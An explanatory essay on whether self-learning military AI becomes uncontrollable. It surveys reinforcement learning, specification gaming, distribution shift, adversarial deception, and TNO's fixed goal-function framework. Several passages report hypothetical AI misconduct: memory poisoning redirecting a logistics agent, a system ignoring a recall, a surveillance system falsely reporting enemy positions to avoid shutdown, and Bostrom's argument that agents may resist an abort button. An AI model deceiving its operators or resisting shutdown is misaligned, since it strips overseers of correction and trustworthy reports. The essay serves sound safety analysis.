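# Do self-learning military machines become uncontrollable? The dispute and the evidence on fixed objectives

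## What a learning military system is and what controlling it means

A learning military system is military equipment or software whose behaviour comes from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules written individually by programmers. Armed forces use or test such systems to recognise objects in images, steer vehicles, plan operations and, in some cases, select targets. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and learning is one of the points people disagree about in the wider debate. Some argue that machines that learn are inherently unpredictable and will escape human control. Others, including defence researchers, reply that a learning machine only gets better at an objective that people have set. The two sides often use "learning", "predictable" and "control" in different senses,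 so these terms need defining first.

The weapons at issue in the CCW talks are lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The US military's definition, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), covers any weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Autonomy in this sense is separate from learning. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines autonomy as a system's freedom in accomplishing its goals, and intelligence as its ability to work out the best course of action. A landmine has a good deal of freedom without learning anything, while an image recogniser that marks vehicles on an analyst's screen has no freedom to act, even though it has learned a great deal.

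### Hand-programmed, frozen and still learning

In a hand-programmed system, people write the rules. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reduces the landmine to one rule: if the weight on the mine lies between two set values, detonate. Air-defence guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which shoot down incoming missiles, follow more elaborate rules. Typically, sensors detect an approaching object, and the software fires if the object's speed and path fall within set ranges (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, 2019).

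A system can also plan without learning. Boulanin and Verbruggen's example is the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile. Its control software uses sensor data, a model of the world and a function that assigns values to possible actions to compute the quickest and most economical route to a target that people have chosen. Software of this type can compute a new route on every flight without past flights changing how it does so.

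A frozen system stops learning before it enters service. Developers train it, usually on large collections of examples, and the training sets its parameters, the many internal numbers that determine which output follows from which input. The developers then fix those numbers. For example, they might train a target recogniser on labelled pictures of military and civilian vehicles and then lock it. According to the ICRC, most civilian applications of machine learning keep training and use separate in this way, because combining them leads to more errors. Developers can confirm that a frozen system's numbers have stayed the same and still be unable to explain why a particular picture produced the answer "tank".

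With in-field learning, the parameters keep changing after activation. A military example would be a radar jammer that tries different signals against an unfamiliar radar and keeps adjusting itself according to which ones work. The ICRC gives a civilian example, the chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, which kept learning from the people who talked to it and was soon repeating extremist views.

Militaries have fielded hand-programmed weapons for decades. The ICRC, using Boulanin and Verbruggen's data, counted 49 existing systems that could select and attack targets without human intervention, and reported in 2019 that such weapons generally ran on simple rule-based software. Boulanin and Verbruggen called machine learning in weapons experimental in 2017, but that description is out of date for frozen systems. The US military's Project Maven has used trained image recognition on drone footage,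 and UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) lists advanced autonomy in drones among the uses AI supports. There is no publicly documented case of a fielded weapon that goes on learning after activation, but the UK Ministry of Defence does plan for the possibility. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to the ministry's own staff and projects, asks planners who expect a system to change in use, for instance through online learning, to set out how they will control and assure those changes.

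Many machines use learning for only some of their functions. In 2019, the ICRC described self-driving cars as generally using learned software to interpret camera images and hand-written rules to decide how to act. A weapon can be divided the same way, so it helps to ask which part of it learned.

### From objective to behaviour

Some learning systems acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The designers supply the score, which is the system's objective, but not the behaviour.

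Suppose designers want to teach a simulated drone to reach a point on a map. They award 10 points for arrival and deduct 1 point for each second in the air. Training has to produce a policy, which is a rule that assigns to every situation either an action or a probability for each possible action. At the start, the policy is close to random.

1. *Trial.* The simulated drone flies under the current policy.
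2. *Score.* The software adds up the points. A flight that arrives after four seconds earns 6, and one that arrives after seven seconds earns 3. A flight that wanders for twenty seconds and never arrives ends on minus 20.
3. *Adjustment.* The training algorithm alters the policy's parameters slightly, so that the actions taken on high-scoring flights become more probable and those taken on low-scoring flights less so.
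4. *Resulting policy.* After thousands or millions of rounds, the drone flies a fast and direct route that nobody programmed.

In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that make the expected total score as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the score at the first moment, r_T the score at the last, and E the average over all the flights that the policy produces in the training environment. A simple version of the adjustment is

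θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, R is the total score of the flight, b is the average score of recent flights, and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a becomes more probable. If the flight beat the average, R − b is positive and the action gains probability. If the flight fell short, it loses some.

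J is an average over the training environment, so a high value measures performance only there. It also includes only what the designers put into the score. If they want the drone to avoid a no-fly zone, they might deduct 5 points for entering it. But if the short cut through the zone saves eight seconds, worth 8 points, the drone gains 3 points overall by entering, and training will favour the short cut. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A constraint, by contrast, rules out an action whatever the score, for example through separate software that rejects any command leading into the zone.

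UNIDIR's primer gives a real case on a far larger scale. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and adjusting towards the moves that raised its chance of winning. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games and another 64 to train the network, but the finished program needed only four to play. UNIDIR concluded from DeepMind's game-playing programs that the method suits narrow problems with a clear goal, a sufficiently constrained environment and interactions that a computer can simulate.

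The gap between 5,064 chips and four reflects the difference between training and use. In the simplest case, the policy is frozen after training and receives no score in service. The objective shaped its parameters during training, and in the field those parameters alone turn each situation into an action. Image recognisers are trained in a similar loop, where the score measures how closely the network's answers match the labels people gave the pictures.

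### Frozen models that still change their behaviour

Language models complicate the idea of a frozen system. A language model is a network that has learned from a very large body of text to produce the next piece of a text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can search files, run programs or send instructions, and read the results before its next step. Its output depends on both its parameters and its context, which is all the text in front of the model at that moment, but freezing fixes only the parameters.

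Suppose a logistics agent at a headquarters routes convoys over a certain bridge until an officer tells it that the bridge is down. It saves a note to a memory file that it rereads at the start of every task, and from then on it sends convoys another way. Its behavior has changed, but its parameters have not. A false report that reaches the memory file, whether through error or hostile text, can redirect convoys just as a true one can. Testing the model with an empty memory therefore covers only part of the system that will be running a month later.

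### Prediction and control

People who call a weapon "unpredictable" may mean that nobody can say what it will do next, that nobody can say what harm it might cause, or that nobody could stop it. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study by Holland Michel (2020), separates technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is whether a machine carries out its task as well as it did in testing or on its training data. Operational predictability is how far users can anticipate what the machine will do on a mission. Operational predictability depends on much besides the software. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a later UNIDIR summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), mentions the users' understanding of the system and the character of the environment, and concludes that predictability is neither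 static nor universally measurable.

The ICRC makes a related distinction between understanding the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome of using it. Its example is a loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, which circles until it detects a certain type of radar signal and then dives on the source. This process is simple, but the person who launches the weapon does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby. That uncertainty does not come from learning, but learned software adds uncertainty about the process itself.

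Predicting each action is the most demanding standard. It requires knowing beforehand, for example, that a drone will turn left at the second junction. Predicting the range of effects is less demanding. It requires knowing that the drone will attack only radars, only inside a given area and only within the next hour. The UK Ministry of Defence makes this distinction when it describes an autonomous system as one whose overall activity may be predictable although its individual actions may not be. The ICRC illustrates it in its account of reinforcement learning with a raindrop that lands on an unknown mountain. The drop will end up in the lake below, but no observer can say by which route or when. With a weapon, the actions that lead to the final result may matter as much as the result itself.

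Commanders can set mission parameters to narrow the range of a weapon's effects even when they cannot predict its individual actions. These parameters are limits on one use of the weapon, such as target types, area and duration. The ICRC accepts that such limits make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable, but holds that some unpredictability always remains.

Another kind of control is the ability to stop or correct a system, which does not require predicting its every move. According to the ICRC, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the situation, enough time to act, and a working means of intervention, such as a radio link or a physical switch. Any of these can be missing or fail. Air-defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Stopping a system is also not always safe. An aircraft cannot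 halt in mid-air, and a pilot who takes over from the autopilot without knowing the state of the aircraft may crash it. A supervisor also still needs some ability to predict what the system will do in order to judge when to step in.

### When the conditions change

Distribution shift occurs when people use a system in conditions that differ from those in which they trained and tested it. The name comes from statistics, where a distribution is a mix of cases in certain proportions. A test draws its examples from one such mix, and the test result is an average over that mix.

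A hypothetical vehicle recogniser is right 99% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in fog. Its developers test it on pictures of which one in twenty shows fog, and they report an accuracy of about 97%. An army then uses it in a valley that is foggy half the time, and its accuracy falls to just under 80%. The accuracy fell because fog is more common in the valley, not because the software changed, and anyone who had the separate figures for fog and clear air could have calculated the drop in advance.

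Other shifts are harder to calculate. If the system meets something that no test contained, such as a new type of vehicle, the test average doesn't indicate how it will perform. The pictures may also stay the same while their meaning changes, as when an army starts moving troops in civilian lorries.

War produces all of these, partly because the enemy tries to cause them. Once enemies learn what a system looks for, they stop showing it, so the US directive on autonomy in weapons requires testing against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service. Enemies also try to deceive the system. Researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and made image-recognition software of the kind used in self-driving cars read it as a speed-limit sign. The ICRC points out that this is already a problem on streets where hardly anyone is trying to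 fool the car. In armed conflict, the user has to assume that the adversary is constantly trying to fool the system.

Smoke, rubble, winter, a new front or a move from civilian to military use can also put a system in conditions it was not tested in. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the difference between civilian and military use the "military delta", and requires its staff to identify it and test for lost performance when they buy a civilian robot that contains AI. Good data from the next war do not exist before it starts, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that high-quality training data for targeting were scarce even by ordinary standards. Holland Michel (2021) concludes in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will certainly fail in ways that cannot be individually anticipated. Time alone can also lead to failure. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington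 think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

When conditions change, a frozen system can rely only on the responses it learned in training, good or bad, until its developers retrain it. A system that learns in the field could adjust immediately, but the enemy would supply part of the data it learns from, and the version in use would no longer be the one that testers approved. The US directive requires a system that has changed in this way to be tested again.

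## The argument that learning makes weapons uncontrollable

The argument takes only a few steps. A weapon that learns behaves in ways that its makers did not write and its users cannot foresee. People can control only what they can foresee. Therefore nobody can control a weapon that learns. Those who argue this way, however, have up to four different reasons for the opening step:

- *Opacity.* People cannot work out from a trained system's parameters why it gave a certain answer, or what it will answer next.
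- *Change after testing.* A system that keeps learning in use is no longer the system that testers approved.
- *Open surroundings.* War produces situations that no developer foresaw, and enemies deliberately produce more.
- *Self-set goals.* A machine that learns will eventually pursue aims that nobody gave it.

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and someone can accept one without accepting the others. A weapon that fails because of opacity, change or unfamiliar surroundings is doing badly at a task people set, while a weapon with its own goals would be working at a different task. In the white paper *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which responds to a draft text from the CCW talks, Colijn and Podar (2025) make all four claims and conclude that people cannot reliably control such weapons. Most other critics rely on only some of them.

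### Opacity

The ICRC bases much of its case on opacity. Most image recognition runs on neural networks, which are large webs of adjustable numbers, and the ICRC describes them as black boxes that produce an answer without explaining it. It gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cats on chairs, which might then recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or mistake a chair for a cat. A network trained to recognise military lorries could likewise learn to respond to the muddy tracks they usually stand on, and its developers might discover this only when it picked out a farm vehicle. The ICRC therefore doubts that armed forces could ever lawfully let machine learning select and attack targets.

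Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, if it fields a system without understanding its behaviour well enough. The paper says that simulations and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, can only partly assess AI systems, and that opacity makes the assessment even less reliable. It adds that after an unlawful attack, courts would struggle to convict operators for "the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* treats the lack of transparency as inherent in machine learning. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns that people may find black-box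 systems hard to understand, challenge or control.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's concern is broader than learning. Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded the campaign, told the CCW talks that both organisations had consistently called for meaningful human control over the use of force. In March 2026, the campaign reminded delegations that the central theme was how to keep human decision-making and control from eroding (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). A hand-programmed weapon that picks its own targets would also fail to meet this demand, because it takes the decision away from people, however well engineers understand its code.

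Experiments support the view that opacity is a practical problem. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a study of image-recognition networks that were generally about as accurate as people. When shown patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped establish US policy on autonomous weapons, worries that these mistakes are unlike the ones people make. Operators therefore cannot use their own sense of what is hard to see to guess when the machine will fail.

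### Change after testing

In 2002, a two-foot robot called Gaak took part in an experiment at the Magna Science Centre in South Yorkshire. Some of the robots searched for food, and others, including Gaak, hunted them. Left unsupervised for fifteen minutes, Gaak moved along a barrier, found a gap, crossed a car park and reached the M1 motorway, where a motorist almost hit it. The University of Oxford's *Escape of the Gaak*, a blog article first published in 2016, cites the episode as evidence that learning machines are unpredictable. One major concern, according to the article, is that nobody can adequately test learning weapons, because they keep changing and developing new capacities. China raised a similar concern in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, and Colijn and Podar warn that self-adaptive systems may alter their own operating parameters beyond what people can monitor.

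The story is weak evidence. The article does not say what Gaak had learned, and a robot with a fixed rule to follow walls would also have found the gap. The reasoning about tests is much stronger. A test measures how a system behaves with one set of parameters, and every later update replaces that set with one that nobody has tested. But this applies only to learning in the field, and gives no reason to distrust a test of a frozen system in the conditions that the test covered.

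Outside those conditions, freezing has a drawback that Colijn and Podar call degradation. If an army changes its uniforms, for example, the recogniser becomes less accurate until somebody retrains it.

### Open surroundings

Testers cannot try every input that a weapon might meet, and the ICRC adds that they cannot know what share of the possible cases they have tried. Enemies make this worse, and Scharre lists hacking, false sensor data and "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a system's predictable reactions to trick it. Predictability can therefore be a weakness in a weapon as well as an advantage.

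The Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares makes a version of this claim in *5 Misconceptions about Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It argues that AI remains brittle and cannot understand context, that enemies can hack autonomous weapons, and that the weapons are hard to stop once operating. The group says its immediate concern is unreliable systems that people can assemble today, rather than complex systems in the distant future.

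Complex machines that do not learn have the same problem. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the US Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had missed the date line's effect on the software. Scharre also reports that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's roughly 20 million lines of software would still contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Scharre concludes that large rule-based programs and neural networks can both be so complex that trained users, and even designers, cannot see how they work.

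Learning does make the problem worse in one respect, because it makes errors harder to trace and fix. If a hand-written program fails at the date line, engineers can search the source code for the instruction responsible, and the ICRC calls such programs relatively transparent for that reason. A neural network contains no such instruction, and retraining it to remove one error may change its other answers. Opacity and open surroundings are objections to all complex autonomous weapons, but they weigh more heavily against learned ones.

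### Goals of the machine's own

Far fewer critics claim that a learning weapon will set its own goals. The University of Oxford article cautiously suggests that a machine able to change the sub-goals under a general order may one day begin to change the goals themselves, but it does not explain how. A sub-goal is a step towards a goal. For example, a machine ordered to halt a convoy might have the sub-goal of destroying a bridge. If it attacks a road junction instead, its goal is still to halt the convoy, and something more would have to happen for that goal to change.

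Colijn and Podar go further, writing that AI systems may develop sub-goals such as self-preservation, may pursue an unintended objective in new situations, and may resist attempts to shut them down. They illustrate these risks with invented scenarios. In one, a system told to reduce enemy presence by minimising the sound of gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. In another, a system ordered to "defend at all costs" ignores a recall because it conflicts with that order. In both cases people supplied the goal and stated it badly. Only one scenario clearly involves an aim that nobody supplied. In it, a surveillance system reports false enemy positions so that its operators will not shut it down for poor performance. Colijn and Podar cite no weapon that has done any of this. The officer who told the widely repeated story of a simulated drone attacking its own operator said it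 described a thought experiment.

The ICRC accepts the other three claims but not this one. It acknowledged in 2019 that a reinforcement learning system might learn to prevent people from deactivating it. But it called the idea that such a system might set or adjust its own goal speculative, given what was understood about the technology at the time. In its view, a system might perform its task unpredictably but would not suddenly take up a completely different one.

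Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the US research organisation CNA, was more dismissive. Lewis found that common fears about military AI did not match the technology or ignored how armed forces use weapons, and asked that narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, be discussed separately from general AI. Both judgements predate the general-purpose language models that armed forces now use, which are hard to classify as narrow AI.

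### Amodei's statement on reliability

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the related but different claim that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. The US military uses Anthropic's Claude language models for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and other work. The Department of War wanted Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of its models and to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), giving this unreliability as the reason for keeping the weapons exception.

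The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon works as intended, without failures or unintended effects. A weapon can be unreliable without having goals, as when a rifle jams. Amodei does not mention machines adopting their own goals, and the rest of his statement fits poorly with the idea that learning machines inevitably escape control. He limits his judgement to "today", accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, and says that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable. He also supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

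The statement also makes a second argument, which is closer to what the campaigners want. Amodei writes that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot exercise the judgement that trained troops show, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist. Varella, reporting on the CCW session that opened four days later, quoted the statement in support of a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons. Amodei's position was narrower, because his company would not supply its models for this use now but might do so later.

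The statement is a manufacturer's judgement of its own kind of product, and it includes no failure rates. It also concerns general-purpose models, so it does not settle whether a small network trained only to recognise radar signals is reliable enough. In the government's reply, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). That objection is about who should decide and does not address whether the models work well enough.

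### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

People may still be able to control a learning weapon that is unpredictable for one of these reasons. An artillery crew cannot say where any one fragment of a shell will land, but it knows roughly how far the fragments fly and chooses its targets accordingly. Conversely, anti-personnel landmines have a simple and entirely predictable mechanism, but their indiscriminate effects led to a treaty banning them in 1997, as the ICRC points out.

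In Scharre's more exact account, control requires that operators can predict how a system will behave where they use it, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it does. A system's damage potential is the harm it can do when it fails, before anyone corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the type of target, the range, the amount of ammunition, the speed of the attacks and the delay before a person can step in.

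The same unpredictable targeting software can lead to a much greater loss of control in one weapon than in another. Scharre imagines two existing anti-radar weapons sharing software that mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it could hit such an object only if one happened to be within its seeker's narrow view. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it would have far more opportunity to find one, and its operators might be unable to recall it. Still, each of these weapons can destroy only one target, and operators who notice the fault can stop launching more. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no human approval could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

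Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* article *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons* that, according to Scharre's study, autonomous weapons "could be uncontrollable" in real-world environments. Scharre's own wording is more careful, and he even calls the idea that complex autonomous systems are "unpredictable" a common misunderstanding. Their behaviour may be predictable and safe in most conditions, but nobody can verify it in all conditions, so operators are unsure where the safe conditions end.

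Limits on each weapon do not remove the danger, however. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. A thousand identical weapons could therefore make the same mistake at the same time, which a thousand soldiers are very unlikely to do. Scharre calls the worst outcome mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

Correcting a failure also requires understanding it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had no learning software, automatic safety systems and operators all reacted within 13 seconds. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong. Opacity can thus weaken both parts of control by making failures harder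 to predict and harder to correct.

Control also has a legal sense, which limits on damage do not satisfy. Even if a weapon can destroy only one vehicle, its user cannot judge whether the attack is lawful without knowing whether that vehicle will be a tank or an ambulance. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC are mainly concerned with this kind of foresight, and their claim is more modest than the claim that nobody can stop the machine. The problem also depends on where the weapon is used. Scharre thinks armed forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in some situations where no civilians are present, such as undersea, if they restrict the time and area enough.

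### Hua's reply

Some legal scholars also argue that unpredictable weapons are uncontrollable. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, sets out this argument in full and then disputes its conclusion. Future weapons that keep learning from their surroundings would be hard to predict, and their decisions would be hard to explain. A supervisor who cannot follow a decision cannot spot an error in time, and in combat there may be no time for explanations. Hua calls this an "inherent uncontrollability" that arguably makes the weapons unlawful, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. Scholars have proposed remedies that include requiring people to judge every attack beforehand and ensuring that they can override the machine at any time.

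Hua answers that the duty is to spare civilians, and that human supervision matters only as far as it helps to do so. Whether it helps is an empirical question. Anger and fear distort people's judgement, and a supervisor may reject a machine's choice because it is counterintuitive. In Hua's example, a weapon plans a strike that will kill ten civilians, and a supervisor overrides it in favour of a target that seems more lawful. The example works only if the supervisor's choice kills more than ten, although the article as printed has it killing fewer. In such a case, Hua argues, the duty of care would require people to insulate the weapon from human control. The ICRC disagrees and regards supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon as absolute minimum requirements.

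Instead of supervision, Hua adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test, under which a weapon is under lawful control if its users can reasonably predict that it will comply with the law of war. They need to predict only the behaviour that affects compliance. Hua also requires developers to test the weapon with different human operators, because some people trust machines too much and others interfere too readily, and to go beyond reasonable predictability where feasible. Many learning systems already maximise the chance of reaching a set goal, so developers could make compliance with the law part of that goal. Hua does not conclude that learning weapons are safe, but favours judging them case by case over banning them all, because some might comply better without human control and others might need it.

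This is a good answer to the claim that unpredictable weapons are uncontrollable by nature, but it does not show that any particular weapon would pass the test. Hua's main evidence that machines could make better decisions is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, where the rules never change and both players can see the whole board. Hua concedes that preparing a system for every eventuality could take "impossibly" large data sets, even in fairly stable surroundings. Users can reasonably predict compliance only if they have good evidence from testing, and Human Rights Watch and the ICRC doubt they can get it.

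The proposal to optimise for compliance has a similar difficulty. Hua expects the extra programming to cost very little, and it may, but developers would still have to define civilian harm in terms that sensors can measure, and the software would have to recognise civilians in conditions where its errors are hardest to foresee.

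## The reply that a fixed objective limits behaviour

Defence researchers who reject the idea that learning makes weapons uncontrollable often argue that a learning machine cannot replace its objective with another. The machine may find ways of raising its score that nobody foresaw, but in their view learning changes only how well it pursues the objective.

A detailed version of this reply comes from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, which works for the country's Ministry of Defence. In a 2019 article in *Militaire Spectator*, Elands, Huizing and colleagues object to the word "autonomous" because it leads people to imagine machines that choose their own ethical goals. They write that a manufacturer, owner or operator in fact assigns the goals. They agree with campaigners that people must decide who lives and who dies, and they propose that people settle most of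 the hard choices before a mission and express them as a mathematical function.

### How the TNO framework works

The Dutch authors call the objective a goal function. It gives each of several goals a weight and combines them into one number. Their example is a self-driving car that has to balance travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. The same car will choose different routes depending on the weights and the traffic.

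Elands and colleagues also considered programming the rules of engagement, the orders on when force is allowed, directly into the machine. Such rules are easy to read, and it is generally clear when someone has broken one. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and when two rules conflict, someone still has to weigh one against the other. With a goal function, people do that weighing in advance. The aim is a machine that decides as qualified people would if they had enough time and information.

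The framework divides the work as follows:

1. The legislature writes an ethical goal function, which puts numbers on legal and moral values, including the laws of war. Ideally it applies to every type of operation.
2. When the government approves a mission, it sets the strategic goals together with the military authorities and issues the rules of engagement.
3. The commander turns these into a mission goal function, which must comply with the ethical one. It assigns a value to every change in the world that an action could bring about.
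4. The machine estimates the current situation, predicts the results of possible courses of action and ranks them by the value of those results.
5. The machine explains the top-ranked course to the commander, who approves or vetoes it.
6. During the mission, the machine reports how well it is doing. If it performs far below expectations or acts against the goal function, the commander or an operator can abort.
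7. If something unlawful happens, a court compares the events with the goal functions and decides who is responsible.

At no point may the machine change its goal function.

The ranking in step 4 also depends on how the software treats uncertainty. Suppose a direct approach has a 90% chance of a result worth 10 and a 10% chance of a result worth −20, while a detour is certain to bring a result worth 5. The direct approach has the better average (9 − 2 = 7), but the detour has the better worst case. Elands and colleagues mention both ways of comparing options but do not choose between them. Two machines with identical goal functions could act differently if they compare options differently, so people have to set the rule for comparing options as well as the weights.

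One attraction of the scheme, according to the article, is that it makes armed forces state what they want. Commanders often measure effort, such as the number of sorties or munitions dropped, and lose sight of the effect. A published ethical goal function would also let parliaments, courts and campaign groups inspect values that programmers now bury in code. But the article gives no example of such a function for war, so readers cannot see how much weight a civilian life would carry against a military goal. If no legislature has written one, a commander may have to write one under time pressure and have it reviewed later.

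Anyone who vetoes a plan that the machine derived from the goal function is accountable for disregarding limits set by higher authority, and may have to answer in court. Elands and colleagues see this as relieving commanders of some of the moral burden in battle. But it also gives a commander who doubts the plan a reason to approve it, which weakens the veto when the goal function might be wrong.

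### The borrowed idea of orthogonality

The separation between a machine's goals and its ability to achieve them comes from *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (2019), by Aliman, Kester and colleagues. Kester also co-wrote the TNO article. The paper places a system's problem-solving ability on one axis and its ethical abilities, which rest on human values encoded as numbers, on another. In the TNO framework, engineers are responsible for problem-solving and legislators for the values, so engineers can improve the planning software without changing the goals.

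This reply rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* about artificial agents in general. According to the thesis, an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction, in principle, on which final goal it can have. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a machine can become a better planner without adopting a different purpose.

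The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and the TNO framework needs more than that. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that it may still be hard in practice to give a highly intelligent agent the goal its designers chose. The philosopher Leonard Dung, who later defended the thesis in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, leaves the same question open, writing that securing desirable goals may be "a hard engineering challenge with a looming risk of failure". Bostrom does say that people can predict something about an agent from the goal its designers gave it. But this assumes that the designers succeeded in making the agent pursue that goal stably, and whether they can do so is the point in dispute.

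Bostrom argues separately that goals tend to last. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it, though its sub-goals can change freely. This supports the claim that objectives stay fixed, but it also implies that the agent has a reason to resist the abort button, since it can do nothing more for its goal once switched off. Bostrom was writing mainly about hypothetical agents far more capable than people. For the argument to apply to a system, the system would need to be able to foresee its own shutdown and act on that forecast.

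### What TNO left open and later changed

Elands and colleagues said in 2019 that research still had to validate their claims. They planned experiments in which people choose between difficult options, to work out the weights. They also called for tests of how well whole systems, including the people in them, serve the ethical goal function, "especially when taking learning capabilities into account". Learning was therefore still an unsolved part of the framework when they proposed it.

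This is because the framework's machine uses its goal function every time it compares courses of action, as a planning program does. If the commander doubles the weight on avoiding damage, the next plan reflects the change. A frozen policy from reinforcement learning usually doesn't use a score once it is in operation, so it would behave as before until somebody retrained it. A planner can also contain learned parts, such as software that recognises vehicles or predicts what they will do next. If these parts are wrong, the planner will optimise its plan for a situation that differs from the real one.

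By 2023, TNO had replaced the goal function at the centre of its method with a repeated cycle of governance, design, configuration and operation. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a position paper for the first global summit on responsible military AI, describes this cycle. The 2019 article had proposed such a feedback loop mainly to keep the ethical goals up to date. In the 2023 method, a team of lawyers, ethicists, military users, engineers and others with an interest examines one system for one context and decides whether to use a mathematical model of harm at all. A set of rules may be enough for a predictable system in a limited setting, such as the Goalkeeper gun. The paper keeps mathematical models mainly for dangerous, fast-moving situations in which people cannot take part in every decision.

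The position paper is also more explicit about the models' limits. It describes moral models and models of the world as approximations by definition. If they do not cover the situation, the operator must take over and decide whether to continue.

The paper uses an invented scenario to show how difficult that could be. Small drones carrying grenades approach a United Nations compound while refugees are walking towards it. The commander uses pictures from her own drone to shoot down only the attacking drones that are not above the refugees. When her screen goes blank, she switches the defence system to fully automatic, because it still receives her drone's data and its designers programmed it not to shoot down drones flying over people. It is less accurate than a skilled operator. Refugees then report that rocket artillery is gathering in the village, and the commander has to decide whether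 to stop countering the drone attack and send her drone to look.

Taking over works only if someone notices that the model no longer fits the situation and has the information to do better. In this scenario, the commander handed over control because she could not see the refugees, and taking it back would not let her see them.

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, a later TNO chapter by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues including Elands and Kester, goes further in the same direction. It lists the ethical goal function among fifteen methods and functions, which also include choosing the training data, training the soldiers, banning use in cities and putting a fence around the machine's workplace. The chapter concludes that no method can guarantee responsible behaviour in every possible situation. TNO's researchers have thus kept the goal function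 as a tool but given up the idea that it could provide all the necessary control by itself.

### Three premises

Apart from its Dutch institutions, the reply is a claim about bounded optimisation, the search for the best-scoring behaviour under an objective that people fix and constraints that people set. To show that learning keeps a machine within the limits people intended, it needs three premises:

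- *Premise A:* the objective stays fixed.
- *Premise B:* the objective captures what people want.
- *Premise C:* the trained system pursues the objective, also in new situations.

The ban on machines changing their goal functions supports only premise A. In Colijn and Podar's scenario, a machine attacks fireworks to reduce the sound of gunfire. Its objective never changes, but premise B fails. As such a machine becomes more capable, it will carry out the wrong task more thoroughly.

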